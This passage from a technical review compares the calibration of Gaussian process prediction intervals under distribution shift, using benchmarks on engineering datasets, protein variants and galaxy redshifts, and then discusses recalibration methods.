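| MatUQ | Six materials datasets | Held-out clusters and sparse regions | No | Prediction error, correlation of uncertainty with error |
| Shifts, weather task | Weather measurements and forecasts | Drift over time | No | Prediction error and uncertainty, but not calibration |
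| WILDS, PovertyMap | Satellite images | Different countries | No | Prediction error only |
| Choi and colleagues | Six UCI regression datasets | Noise added to inputs | No | Prediction error, agreement between uncertainty and error |
| Lawal and colleagues | Seven engineering datasets | Biased sampling, held-out tails, changes of regime | Yes | Coverage, width, Winkler score and others |

In the table, only the benchmark of Lawal and colleagues measures the coverage of a GP's intervals on shifted regression data. More specialised tests on proteins and galaxies also include GPs. The poor coverage of neural networks elsewhere in the table does not carry over to GPs, because a network's variance need not grow with distance from the data as a stationary GP's does. The gap splits of Foong and colleagues could provide more evidence with little computation, since the concrete, energy and yacht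 datasets have about 1,000 rows or fewer and an exact GP can be fitted to each quickly.

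## What a graded test on engineering data found

Lawal and colleagues trained a GP and eleven other methods on seven public engineering datasets and counted how many test outcomes fell inside each method's 95% intervals. They tested three levels of shift and repeated every experiment with five random seeds, which changed the data split and the starting point of training.

### The datasets and the three grades

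Most datasets have a shift variable, such as the age of the concrete, along which the test data move away from the training data. The table shows how the hardest grade splits each dataset.

| Dataset | Rows | Output | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 1,030 | Compressive strength | Up to 28 days old | Older than 28 days |
| Energy | 768 | Heating load of a building | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% |
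| Power plant | 9,568 | Electrical output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% of hours |
| Yacht | 308 | Resistance of the hull | Froude number up to 0.35 | Froude number above 0.35 |
| Naval | 11,934 | Decay of a turbine's compressor | Up to 21 knots | 24 and 27 knots |
| C-MAPSS | 45,351 | Remaining life of a jet engine | Engines with compressor faults | Engines with compressor and fan faults |
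| Air Quality | 7,344 | Carbon monoxide concentration | Before 1 December 2004 | From 1 December 2004 |

The Froude number measures a ship's speed relative to the length of its hull.

The first grade, "in distribution", contains no shift. Lawal and colleagues train on a random 70% of the source rows in the table and test on the other 30%. For the second grade, soft shift, they draw a new source with the logistic rule described earlier, using $k=1.5$, then train new models and use the remaining rows as the target. For the third grade, hard shift, they test the models from the first grade on the target rows in the table.

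The Energy data come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Energy Efficiency* (2012), which contains simulated heating loads for 768 buildings based on 12 shapes. Of these, 48 have no windows, and the rest are split equally among glazing areas of 10%, 25% and 40% of the floor area. For the in-distribution test, the model trains on 370 of the 528 buildings with glazing up to 25% and predicts the heating loads of the other 158.

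Under soft shift, a building with 10% glazing has an 82% chance of being placed in the source, compared with 13% for a building with 40% glazing. About 32 of the 240 buildings with 40% glazing end up in the source, and about 22 of those are in the training set, or roughly two for each shape. Buildings with 40% glazing make up 8% of the source and 54% of the target, so their density ratio is about 6.4. In the error bound of Ma and colleagues, a ratio of that size has the same effect as losing five sixths of the measurements. Under hard shift, the training set has no buildings with 40% glazing, and the model has to predict all 240.

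### Average coverage and width

The GP has a separate length-scale for each input. Lawal and colleagues fit its parameters by marginal likelihood and choose between three kernels (squared exponential, Matérn-5/2 and Matérn-3/2) by the Winkler score on held-out source rows. They also test a conformalised GP, for which they set aside a fifth of the training rows and multiply the GP's standard deviations by the factor that gives the right coverage on those rows.

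The neural methods are a variational Bayesian network, a dropout network, an ensemble of five networks and a quantile network, which predicts both ends of the interval directly. Three other methods build intervals from decision trees, which split the inputs at thresholds and predict from the training outcomes in each group. The quantile forest takes its interval from the spread of those outcomes, LightGBM fits each end of the interval separately, and NGBoost predicts a mean and a standard deviation. The table gives averages over the seven datasets, with interval width and point error (root-mean-square error) as fractions of the output range.

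| Method | Coverage in distribution | Coverage, soft shift | Worst subgroup, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Width, hard shift | Point error, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Conformalised GP | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Bayesian network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 0.31 | 0.23 |
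| Ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Quantile network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| LightGBM | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| NGBoost | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Much of the GP's small shortfall in in-distribution coverage comes from C-MAPSS, where coverage is 86%. Coverage on the other six datasets averages about 94%. C-MAPSS contains many consecutive readings from each engine, and the GP treats the noise in those readings as independent, which probably makes it overconfident about engines outside its training data.

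Under soft shift, the GP's coverage is only 79% in the worst subgroup. On the concrete, yacht and naval data, the subgroups are bands of the shift variable, so coverage in the worst one shows how the intervals deteriorate along the shift. Conformalising the GP raises coverage in the worst subgroup to 90%. This correction multiplies every standard deviation by the same factor, so the GP's intervals under soft shift seem to have been too narrow overall but to have widened in roughly the right places.

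The two GPs have the highest coverage of these methods under hard shift, but also the widest intervals. Strengths in the concrete data range from 2.33 to 82.6 MPa, according to SCI2S's *Concrete Compressive Strength data set*. A width of 0.56 would therefore mean a prediction such as 40 ± 22 MPa, which is too wide for most engineers to approve a mix.

The tree methods have the smallest point errors under hard shift, but their intervals cover at most 55% of outcomes because they stay the same beyond the last threshold. On Energy, the quantile forest predicts an average heating load of 22.8 kWh/m² at 40% glazing, the value it learned at 25%, while the observed average is 25.4. All the tree-based methods, including conformalised ones, cover between 2% and 4% of outcomes on Energy and none on Yacht.

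The ensemble continues the trend on Energy and predicts 24.5. Across the datasets, the width of its intervals has a median rank correlation of 0.65 with the size of its errors, so the intervals are often widest where its predictions are worst. They are still too narrow, with 60% coverage. For all the methods that always return an interval, coverage falls most where point errors grow most, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 77 pairs of method and dataset.

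### Extrapolation without the changes of regime

Two of the seven hard shifts are conditional shifts with wide overlap between source and target inputs, so they do not test calibration under covariate shift. The C-MAPSS target engines have a fan fault that no input records, so the same sensor readings can correspond to a different remaining life than in the source. For the Air Quality data, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Air Quality* (2016) documents drift in the sensors and in the relation between their readings and the true concentrations.

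The soft grade has the same problem on these datasets. For C-MAPSS, its source contains every engine that has only compressor faults and a random fifth of the others. For Air Quality, the soft grade selects rows by date, which is not an input. So the GP's 87% under soft shift is also a mixed average.

On Air Quality, the two GPs had the lowest coverage of any method under hard shift, at 71–72%. In a refit with one seed, the GP covered 93–97% of held-out hours from before December but only 69–74% in each month from December to March. Nearly all the winter readings stay within their earlier ranges, so they would do little to widen the GP's intervals.

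The published averages give a rough range for the GP's coverage on the other five datasets, which test extrapolation. Its 70% average over all seven datasets means the coverages add up to about 490 percentage points. Air Quality contributes 71 or 72 of these, and C-MAPSS at most 99, the highest coverage any method reached there, so the five extrapolations must average at least 63%. They cannot average much more than 70%, because every method did worse under extrapolation than under the changes of regime.

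The same calculation is more precise for the conformalised GP, whose coverage on C-MAPSS was 99%. It averages about 71% on the five extrapolations, made up of very different results:

| Dataset | Coverage of the conformalised GP |
|---|---|
| Concrete | 100% |
| Power plant | Above 90%, inferred from the average |
| Energy | 72% |
| Naval | 54% |
| Yacht | 32% |

The average is therefore a poor guide to results on a new problem. The Yacht dataset resembles the earlier example of the rising line because hull resistance climbs steeply above a Froude number of 0.35. Above that threshold, the typical method's point error was 70 times its in-distribution error.

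Separating the two kinds of shift makes a bigger difference to the other methods. The eleven methods that always return an interval had an average coverage of 46% under extrapolation and 81% under the changes of regime. The usual ranking of these methods, with GPs at the top, comes only from the extrapolations.

### How the kernel changed coverage on Naval and Energy

Lawal and colleagues ran the GPs both with a fixed squared exponential kernel and with the kernel that did best on held-out source rows. On Naval, the selected kernel was a Matérn in all five runs. On Energy, changing the kernel had the opposite effect on coverage.

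| Dataset | Model | Squared exponential | Selected kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval | GP | 100% | 80% |
| Naval | Conformalised GP | 100% | 54% |
| Energy | GP | 8% | 48% |
| Energy | Conformalised GP | 25% | 72% |

For the plain GP, a 20-point loss on Naval and a 40-point gain on Energy together change the seven-dataset average by only 3 points. A reader who saw only the averages might conclude that the kernel hardly matters.

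The perfect coverage on Naval means little, because the intervals were on average 1.99 times as wide as the output range. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Condition Based Maintenance of Naval Propulsion Plants* (2014), a simulator combined every ship speed with every compressor condition, from 0.95 to 1 in steps of 0.001. The same 51 outputs therefore occur equally often at every speed. Using the same interval for every input, from 0.951 to 0.999, would cover 96% of the targets with a width of 0.96 times the range.

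The GP with a selected Matérn kernel did worse than that fixed interval on both coverage and width, covering 80% of outputs with an average width of 1.39. Intervals this wide would contain every possible output if they were centred on the middle of the range, so most of the misses probably came from predicted means that moved far from the middle as the GP extrapolated. A GP that had fully returned to a sensible prior would have had a predictive standard deviation equal to that of the outputs. Its intervals would have been about 1.15 times as wide as the range and would have covered every output. The squared exponential GP's average width implies a standard deviation about 1.7 times that of the outputs, so its fitted signal variance was much too high for the target.

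On Energy, the squared exponential kernel had the opposite problem, with intervals that were too narrow. A simplified calculation suggests why. It uses one building shape with exact heating loads at glazing areas of 0%, 10% and 25%, and a length-scale of 50 percentage points for each kernel. At 40% glazing, the posterior standard deviation is 0.05 times the signal standard deviation under the squared exponential kernel and 0.36 times under Matérn-3/2. Functions drawn from the squared exponential prior are so smooth that the three known loads almost determine the fourth. Draws from the Matérn-3/2 prior can bend more sharply, so its interval is about seven times as wide.

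That calculation holds the parameters fixed, but a modeller refits them after changing the kernel. The Naval result shows that refitting can reverse the effect, giving the rougher kernel narrower intervals. Choosing a Matérn kernel, which the theory on dense data supports, therefore gives no protection in extrapolation.

Even with the selected kernel, the plain GP's intervals covered fewer than half of the outcomes on Energy. In the run that Lawal and colleagues plotted, the GP's average prediction at 40% glazing was 21.9 kWh/m², 3.5 kWh/m² too low and below the trees' prediction. That shortfall is about 9% of the output range, based on the heating loads of 6.01 to 43.1 listed by Yellowbrick, a Python library that distributes the data. More glazing raises the heating load, but the GP's prediction had begun to return towards the prior mean.

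### Tuning on source data

Lawal and colleagues tested whether the gains from tuning, of which kernel selection is one case, carry over to shifted data. For eight methods, including the GP, they compared a default configuration with the one that had the best Winkler score on held-out source rows. They then checked, across 280 combinations of method, dataset and seed, whether larger gains on those rows went with larger gains on each test set.

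| Test set | Rank correlation with the gain on source data | Tuned version beat the default |
|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 0.33 | 59% of cases |
| Soft shift | 0.40 | 58% of cases |
| Hard shift | 0.04 | 49% of cases |

Tuning helped about as often under soft shift as without any shift, because the source still has data where the target lies. Under hard shift, choosing at random between the tuned and default versions would have worked as well as tuning. The correlation was near zero even though there were large changes in both directions. For the conformalised GP, the selected kernel made the Winkler score 419% worse on Naval and 60% better on Energy.

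Only 35 of the 280 combinations involve the GP, so the correlation mostly describes neural networks and trees. The kernels selected for the GP were fairly consistent: Matérn-3/2 in 20 runs, Matérn-5/2 in 8 and the squared exponential in 7. That consistency reflects what suits the source data, and the Naval and Energy results show that it implies little about the target.

### How far the results carry over

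All three candidate kernels are stationary, and none includes a linear trend, although heating load rises with glazing and hull resistance rises with speed. The results therefore apply to the GPs that standard software offers by default. Encoding the known trend, as Baten and colleagues did for the hardening of concrete, might give much better coverage, but if the trend stopped, it might give narrow intervals that miss the true values.

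Lawal and colleagues also capped training sets at 3,000 rows and, above 2,000, replaced the exact GP with an approximation that uses 200 inducing points. Under hard shift, they used the approximation for Naval, the power plant, C-MAPSS and Air Quality. They selected kernels on at most 1,500 rows, few enough for an exact GP, so on these datasets they chose a kernel for the exact GP and then used it in the approximate one. The Naval comparison may partly reflect this switch. The Energy comparison isn't affected, since its GPs are exact and train on 370 buildings.

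Each dataset has one shift variable and one threshold, and the soft grade has one steepness. The benchmark can show that coverage is lower at 40% glazing than at 25% or less, but it cannot locate where the intervals begin to fail. Three of the datasets (Energy, Naval and C-MAPSS) come from simulators, and only Air Quality records a real deployment over time.

The number of datasets limits the statistical conclusions most. On Concrete, Energy and Yacht, all five seeds use the same target rows under hard shift, so repeating the experiment measures how much training varies, not how the GP would do on another material or building. A test for systematic differences between the methods' Winkler scores under hard shift found none ($p=0.63$), but with seven datasets it could easily have missed real ones. The GP's coverage fell 23 points from the first grade of shift to the third, but the drop was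 not statistically significant (adjusted $p=0.20$) because coverage rose on some datasets and fell sharply on others.

Five extrapolations are still enough to cast doubt on the priors. If all five GPs had correct priors, and each covered either its whole target, with probability 0.95, or none of it, an average coverage of 70% or less would require at least two complete misses, which has a probability of about 2%. The all-or-nothing assumption allows for strongly correlated errors.

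## What tests on proteins and galaxies found

Most of the hard shifts in the engineering data were along a measured quantity such as age or speed, so it was obvious which inputs were far from the training data. Proteins are chains of amino acids and have no such scale, so the modeller has to turn each chain into numbers before a GP can measure the distance between two proteins.

### From a few mutations to many

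Greenman, Amini and Yang compared a GP with six other methods in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for protein engineering*. Their data come from FLIP (Fitness Landscape Inference for Proteins), a public benchmark with splits that imitate how laboratories collect data. They used eight of its 15 tasks, from three datasets.

| Dataset | What it describes | Measurements | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|
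| GB1 | Variants of an antibody-binding protein domain | 8,733 | Random; 1, 2 or 3 mutations vs. the rest |
| AAV | Variants of a virus's shell protein | 284,009 | Random; 7 mutations vs. the rest; sampled vs. designed variants |
| Meltome | Heat stability of proteins from 13 species | 27,951 | Random |

A mutation replaces one amino acid of the natural protein, the wild type, with another. In the "1 vs. rest" split, models train on variants with a single mutation and predict variants with more. Groth, Kerrn and colleagues (2024) point out in *Kermut* that the GB1 variants differ at only four positions. Each position allows 19 substitutions, so there are at most 76 single mutants to learn from.

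Greenman and colleagues gave the models two kinds of input. The first was a one-hot encoding, which marks the amino acid at each position with a one among zeros. The second was an embedding from ESM-1b, a language model trained on protein sequences. ESM-1b represents each position with 1,280 numbers, which the researchers averaged over the whole protein.

The GP had a constant mean and a rational quadratic kernel, which is stationary and equivalent to a mixture of squared exponentials with different length-scales. Bayesian ridge regression is a linear model with a Gaussian prior on its weights, so it is equivalent to a GP with a linear kernel. The other five methods were versions of a convolutional neural network: one with dropout, an ensemble of five, one with uncertain weights in the last layer, and two that output their own uncertainty.

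No method was best throughout, but the GP and ridge regression often had a smaller miscalibration area than the networks. On AAV and GB1, the harder splits raised prediction error substantially but usually raised the miscalibration area only slightly. Most models' intervals widened with the shift on GB1 but stayed about the same width on AAV. Ridge regression often had high coverage and wide intervals.

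The ensemble was often among the most accurate networks but also among the worst calibrated. The intervals from the ensemble, dropout and the last-layer method all leave out measurement noise, as the ensemble's did in the study by Kompa and colleagues. So part of the GP's advantage over these three methods may have little to do with the shift.

On the hardest splits, the rank correlation between uncertainty and error was near zero for most methods, so an engineer could not have used their intervals to pick out the more reliable predictions, even where average calibration was good. A GP with a correct prior can also have a near-zero correlation once its intervals have reached their maximum width.

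The eight tasks provide limited evidence on GPs because exact GPs needed too much memory for every AAV task and for Meltome with one-hot inputs. All the GP results under a designed shift therefore come from one protein, GB1, in three overlapping splits that cover mutations at the same four positions.

Embeddings did not consistently improve the uncertainties. Models using embeddings ranked the errors better than models using one-hot inputs in 29 of 51 comparisons, with no clear relation to the size of the shift. They ranked the measured outcomes better in only 21 of 51, but the gain was often substantial on hard splits such as "1 vs. rest".

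### What one more mutation does to the variance

With one-hot inputs, we can calculate how a GP responds to additional mutations. Two variants that differ at $d$ positions are a squared distance of $2d$ apart, so under a squared exponential kernel their correlation is $\rho^d$, where $\rho=e^{-1/\ell^2}$. Suppose the modeller has exact measurements of the wild type and every single mutant. The posterior variance of a variant with $k$ mutations is then

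$$v_k=\sigma_f^2\left[1-\rho^{2k}-k\rho^{2k-2}(1-\rho^2)\right].$$

The posterior variance is zero for a single mutant and approaches the signal variance as mutations accumulate, at a rate that depends on the length-scale. If $\rho=0.9$, the posterior standard deviation is 19%, 31% and 41% of its maximum for two, three and four mutations. If $\rho=0.3$, it is 91%, 99% and almost 100%, so the uncertainty is already near its maximum at two mutations and barely rises after that.

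In *A systematic analysis of regression models for protein engineering*, Michael, Kæstel-Hansen and colleagues (2024) tested GPs with linear, squared exponential and Matérn-5/2 kernels, along with two simpler methods. They expected the GPs' variance to grow with distance from the wild type, but it did so only with the linear kernel. They attribute this partly to that kernel's growing prior variance.

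A linear GP's growing variance still leaves out an important source of error. On one-hot inputs, a linear model predicts a multiple mutant by adding up the effects of its single mutations. With a very wide prior and one noisy measurement of the wild type and of each single mutant, the variance of that prediction is

$$\left[k+(k-1)^2\right]\sigma_n^2,$$

or three times the noise variance for two mutations and 13 times for four. All of it comes from measurement noise. If two mutations interact, so that their joint effect differs from the sum, the model has no variance to cover the difference. Biologists call such interactions epistasis, and the four GB1 positions are known for them.

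A test on real multiple mutants was more favourable to GPs. Michael and colleagues used variants of an antitoxin protein, ParD, with one to four mutations. The GPs were better calibrated than the other methods when extrapolating to more mutations, although calibration was generally worse than on the study's single-mutant datasets. Most single mutants still worked but none of the quadruple mutants did, so errors on distant variants could shrink simply because the outcomes were nearly constant.

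### A kernel built for protein variants

One-hot inputs fail in a different way if the test variants have mutations at positions that never mutated in training. Each of these variants differs from each single mutant in the training set at exactly two positions, so a stationary GP gives them all the same prediction and the same interval. Groth and colleagues tried a kernel based on this kind of distance and got constant predictions.

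Their own model, Kermut, is a GP with a kernel that can compare different positions. For two single mutants $x$ and $x'$, its main part is the product

$$k^1(x,x')=\lambda\,k_H(x,x')\,k_p(x,x')\,k_d(x,x').$$

The factor $k_H$ is large if the two mutated positions have similar surroundings in the folded protein. Groth and colleagues compare the surroundings with ProteinMPNN, a network that estimates which amino acids would suit each position of a given structure. A mutation deep inside the protein can thus inform the prediction for another buried position that has no mutations in the training data. $k_p$ is large if ProteinMPNN assigns the two new amino acids similar probabilities, and $k_d$ is large if the positions are physically close. For variants with several mutations, the kernel sums $k^1$ over all pairs of mutations. The kernel also has a second part, a squared exponential kernel on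 embeddings from ESM-2, a successor of ESM-1b.

The prior mean also contains biological knowledge, because it is a linear function of an ESM-2 score that compares the probability of the new amino acid with that of the original one.

Groth and colleagues tested Kermut on 217 datasets from ProteinGym, a benchmark of protein variants. They split each dataset into five parts in three ways. One split is random, one holds out every fifth position, and one holds out a continuous fifth of the chain. The table shows the average rank correlation between predicted and measured outcomes. ProteinNPT is a large neural network designed for this task.

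| Split | Model on one-hot inputs | ProteinNPT | Kermut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Every fifth position | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Continuous segment | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Kermut's variance was smallest on the random split, larger under the shift created by holding out every fifth position, and largest when whole segments were held out. For the main version of the kernel, the gap between stated and observed coverage averaged 0.051, and the ENCE, the average relative gap between predicted and actual errors, was 0.17. The coverage gap stayed small on the two splits with held-out positions, but the ENCE was higher there than on the random split.

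Within each split, the stated uncertainties varied little between variants. They were therefore a better guide to whether a whole test set was unfamiliar than to which variants would have large errors. On one viral protein, the relation between stated and actual errors was particularly poor at the held-out positions. Groth and colleagues also found that Kermut was better calibrated than a GP with only a squared exponential kernel on the embeddings. This held on nearly every measure and split, the exception being Kermut's ENCE when it was trained on single mutants and tested on double mutants.

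Double mutants may be harder because the structural part of the kernel treats the effects of mutations as additive. This part sums over pairs of mutations, so its prior variance for $k$ mutations lies between $k\lambda$ and $k^2\lambda$ and, unlike that of a stationary kernel, grows with distance from the wild type. But exact measurements of both single mutants would leave the structural part with no variance for their combination, and only the embedding part could allow for an interaction.

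On 51 datasets with double mutants, Kermut's predictive variance was large in this extrapolation. Its mean squared error, in units of the variance of the training outcomes, was 0.81, compared with 0.58 for a version with a constant prior mean and 0.51 for the GP with only the embedding kernel. All three ranked the variants about equally well. Kermut's prior mean adds up the ESM-2 scores of the two mutations, and a slope fitted to single mutants probably exaggerates their combined damage, since a second mutation can do little further harm to a protein that has already lost its function.

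The GB1 data combine these difficulties. On "1 vs. rest", Kermut's predictions had a rank correlation of −0.14 with the outcomes. With a constant prior mean, Kermut reached 0.37, slightly below the plain embedding GP's 0.40. Groth and colleagues explain that the four positions in the data give the structural kernel too little to compare and that these positions interact strongly. When the training data included variants with up to three mutations, Kermut reached 0.77 and the plain GP 0.73. Knowledge about proteins helped with unseen positions, but the assumption of additivity did not suit this protein.

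### Why an earlier comparison favoured ensembles

*Effective Surrogate Models for Protein Design with Bayesian Optimization* (Gruver, Stanton and colleagues, 2021) found that ensembles of neural networks were more robust to shift than GPs, which seems to contradict the FLIP results. The paper tested two GPs, one that compared protein sequences by their shared substrings and one that applied a Matérn-5/2 kernel to embeddings from a language model.

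A genetic algorithm created the shift by producing sequences with steadily increasing scores. Each model trained on 500 sequences from the first ten rounds and predicted the scores of 500 from the last ten. Averaged over nine tasks, the GPs were well calibrated on data like their training data, but their accuracy and calibration deteriorated sharply on the later sequences. Ensembles that took the sequences directly as input continued to perform well, but an ensemble that used the embeddings did not, so the representation may account for some of the embedding GP's failure.

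The size of the GP's errors depends on the direction of the shift. The later sequences score higher than most of the training sequences, so a GP that returns to its prior mean underestimates nearly all of them. Extra mutations, by contrast, usually damage a protein, but its function cannot fall much below zero, which limits how far the outcomes can be from the GP's prediction.

The scores were also computed rather than measured in a laboratory, so they presumably contain no measurement noise, and an ensemble is not penalised for leaving noise out of its intervals. One of the three scoring functions was a convolutional network, which may have favoured the convolutional ensemble on a third of the tasks.

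Even a GP with a correct prior could fail this test, because the choice of target inputs depended on outcomes the models had not seen. The genetic algorithm chose its last sequences using the true scores of sequences from after the tenth round. A real design project avoids this problem if the model's own predictions guide the choice of sequences.

One task illustrates how a GP's variance can grow under shift, but more slowly than its errors. The GP was more uncertain than the ensemble everywhere far from the training data, and Gruver and colleagues judged its uncertainties better calibrated there. But its errors also grew faster as the optimiser moved away from that data.

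### Galaxies beyond the training sample

Astronomers estimate a galaxy's distance from its redshift, the stretching of its light by the expansion of the universe. Measuring redshift precisely requires a spectrum, so large surveys predict it from brightness in a few colour filters. In *Scalable Logistic Gaussian Process Density Regression with Kinetic Langevin Sampling* (October 2026), Paulin, Jung and Benczúr predict redshift from one magnitude (a measure of brightness), four colours and the five measurement errors.

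Galaxies of different types at different redshifts can have similar colours, so the distribution of possible redshifts may have two peaks. Ordinary GP regression would predict a single Gaussian. Paulin and colleagues instead put a GP prior on a function $g(u,x)$, where $u$ is the redshift on a transformed scale from 0 to 1, and define the density as

$$p(u\mid x)=\frac{e^{g(u,x)}}{\int_0^1 e^{g(t,x)}\,dt}.$$

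This is a logistic GP. Its intervals come from the shape of this density, and the posterior variance formula for ordinary GP regression does not apply to them. As in ordinary GPs, $g$ returns to zero far from the training data, leaving a density that barely depends on the galaxy.

The training data are sample A from each of two public catalogues, Happy and Teddy, with about 75,000 galaxies per catalogue. Sample B follows the same distribution as A, while samples C and D follow different ones. The comparison model is TabPFN-3.5, a neural network pretrained on synthetic tables. It uses the training table to predict a distribution for each new row.

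On sample B, the logistic GP was very well calibrated. The distribution of its PIT values differed from a uniform distribution by at most about half a percentage point in both catalogues. When Paulin and colleagues divided the test galaxies in their benchmarks into ten groups by magnitude, the GP's central 90% intervals covered between 89.0% and 90.6% in every group.

On Teddy C and D, the model's average log-loss (NLL) was infinite. Its transformed scale covers a bounded range of redshifts, set by the training sample, and the model gives zero density to any redshift above that range. Since $-\log 0=\infty$, a single galaxy above the range makes the average infinite, and on Teddy C one galaxy in 97,980 did so. A Gaussian prediction would have given that galaxy a large but finite loss. We can therefore infer from the infinite score that the output range is faulty, but almost nothing about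 the other galaxies.

Paulin and colleagues therefore also compared the models on the galaxies within the range. This comparison favours the GP because it leaves out some of the GP's worst predictions. In the table, "unusual" galaxies have a magnitude or colour outside the central 99.8% of the training values. The log-loss gap is how much worse the GP did than TabPFN-3.5.

| Test sample | Unusual galaxies | Galaxies above the range | Log-loss gap | Largest PIT gap, GP | Largest PIT gap, TabPFN-3.5 |
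|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy B | 1–2% | 0 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Happy C | 1–2% | 7 | 0.021 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| Happy D | 11% | 26 | 0.033 | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| Teddy B | 1–2% | 0 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Teddy C | 1–2% | 1 | 0.008 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Teddy D | 95% | 35 | 1.33 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

On Happy, the GP's log-loss fell further behind TabPFN-3.5's as the shift grew, yet the GP was slightly better calibrated on C and D. The growing gap probably reflects less precise predictions more than miscalibrated ones. On Teddy D, the GP did poorly on both log-loss and calibration. Its log-loss was 1.33 worse than TabPFN-3.5's, which means the density it assigned to the true redshifts was 3.8 times lower in geometric mean. Its stated probabilities were off by up to 22 percentage points, though TabPFN-3.5 was also poorly calibrated there.

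To find the cause, Paulin and colleagues measured the size of $g$. For the typical galaxy in Teddy D, $g$ was half as large as in the training data, so the model had partly returned to its prior. But $g$ shrank almost as much on Happy D, where the predictions remained good. The return to the prior shows that the GP responded to the shift, but the usefulness of its predictions also depends on how well the remaining density fits the new galaxies.

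### What the GP counts as distance

A GP's variance can respond only to differences that its kernel registers. The kernels in these studies register very different things.

| Input or kernel | Two inputs are close if | A difference the GP may miss |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot sequence | They share most amino acids | One substitution is harmless and another ruins the protein |
| Averaged embedding | The language model represents them similarly | A single damaging mutation in a long protein |
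| Kermut's structural kernel | Their mutations have similar surroundings and likelihoods | Two mutations interact |
| Magnitudes and colours | They look alike through every filter | The galaxies are of different types |

If a mutation changed the embedding only at its own position, the averaged embedding of a protein with 300 amino acids would move by just 1/300 of that change. A GP trained on variants of a single protein can compensate with a short length-scale, but one trained on Meltome has to fit its length-scale to differences between whole proteins from 13 species. It may then treat a mutant of a familiar protein as practically the same input and give it a narrow interval, even if the mutation destroys the protein's stability. The effect resembles feature collapse, but it can occur without any training of the embedding.

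Magnitudes and colours are easier to check because each has a familiar range. Checking them would have warned a user about Teddy D, where 95% of the galaxies were unusual, before any redshift was known. The same check would have missed the milder deterioration on Happy C, where no more galaxies were unusual than in sample B. The two samples may still have differed in their combinations of values or in the mix of galaxy types behind the same colours.

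Michael and colleagues note that even the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar proteins can depend on the encoding. The encoding can also change the kind of shift. If $z$ is the representation of a sequence $x$, and the outcome depends on $x$ alone, the relation that the GP learns is

$$p(y\mid z)=\int p(y\mid x)\,p(x\mid z)\,dx.$$

The first factor stays the same under covariate shift. The second describes which sequences share a representation, and it can differ between source and target unless $z$ retains everything about $x$ that affects the outcome. A covariate shift in the sequences can therefore become a conditional shift in the representation, and the GP's variance does not reflect this change.

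Michael and colleagues describe an industrial dataset from a laboratory that improved a protein over several rounds, each time building on the best variants so far, until some had 21 mutations. The number of mutations therefore predicted performance well, although adding mutations at random does not generally improve a protein. With a random split, the predictions of a random forest on ESM-2 embeddings had a correlation of 0.94 with the measurements. When the model was trained on earlier rounds and tested on later ones, the rank correlation was 0.19.

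## Correcting the intervals or declining to predict

When a GP's intervals fail on a shifted test set, the modeller can recalibrate them by adjusting their width to match observed errors. How much this helps depends on whether the modeller has only source data, unlabelled target inputs as well, or some labelled target outcomes.

### Recalibrating on source data

The simplest correction multiplies every predictive standard deviation $s(x)$ by the same factor. The modeller holds out $n$ source points, fits the GP to the rest and computes the absolute standardised errors $|z_i|$ on the held-out points. The conformalised GP that Lawal and colleagues tested uses the interval $\mu(x_*) \pm q\,s(x_*)$, where $q$ replaces 1.96 and is the $\lceil 0.95(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest of these errors.

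If the new point comes from the same distribution as the held-out points, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ errors. The interval therefore contains the outcome with probability at least 0.95, even if the prior is wrong. That probability is an average over held-out sets and new inputs, and the guarantee requires held-out points as hard to predict as new ones. When Lawal and colleagues held out whole engines from the jet-engine data, the conformalised GP covered 96% of outcomes for unseen engines. Coverage was 91% when they held out random rows, which left other rows from the same engines in the GP's training data.

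Under shift, the factor can be too small or too large. Suppose the one-measurement model assumes a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, but the true signal variance is 4. Held-out points close to the measurement give a factor of 1.0 because coverage there is already right, but the intervals far away need a factor of 2.0. If instead the signal variance is correct and the true noise variance is 0.04, the same held-out points give a factor of 2.0. Applying it to the distant intervals, which were nearly correct, raises their coverage to 99.99%. In the engineering benchmark, conformalising the GP raised coverage on Energy and lowered it on Naval. Rivera's variance correction has the same weakness because it also learns from errors at source inputs.

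How much protection remains depends on the density ratio $w(x)=p_T(x)/p_S(x)$. If it never exceeds $B$, then

$$\int \big(1-c(x)\big)\,p_T(x)\,dx \;\le\; B\int \big(1-c(x)\big)\,p_S(x)\,dx,$$

where $c(x)$ is the coverage at input $x$. The target miss rate is at most $B$ times the source miss rate, so 95% coverage on the source guarantees 90% on the target for $B=2$ and nothing for $B=20$. A modeller who knows $B$ can aim for a miss rate of $0.05/B$ on the source instead. For the milder Energy split, where $B$ is about 6.4, this means 99.2% intervals and at least 127 held-out buildings. The benchmark's protocol leaves only about 54.

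### More flexible corrections

A single factor keeps the shape of the GP's variance. Capone and colleagues change the shape too. They keep the predicted mean and give the standard deviation its own kernel parameters $\theta$. For each quantile level $\delta$, they choose

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \big[\beta_\delta(\theta)\,s_\theta(x_i)\big]^2,$$

where the sum runs over held-out points and $\beta_\delta(\theta)$ is the $\delta$-quantile of the held-out errors divided by $s_\theta(x_i)$. Every candidate $\theta$ is thus calibrated on the held-out points, and the optimiser picks the one with the narrowest intervals there. On new data from the same distribution, their theorem puts the frequency of outcomes below the quantile within $1/(n+1)$ of $\delta$. On random splits of the concrete data, the average width of their 95% intervals was 0.93, compared with 2.5 for ordinary rescaling, with almost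 the same calibration error.

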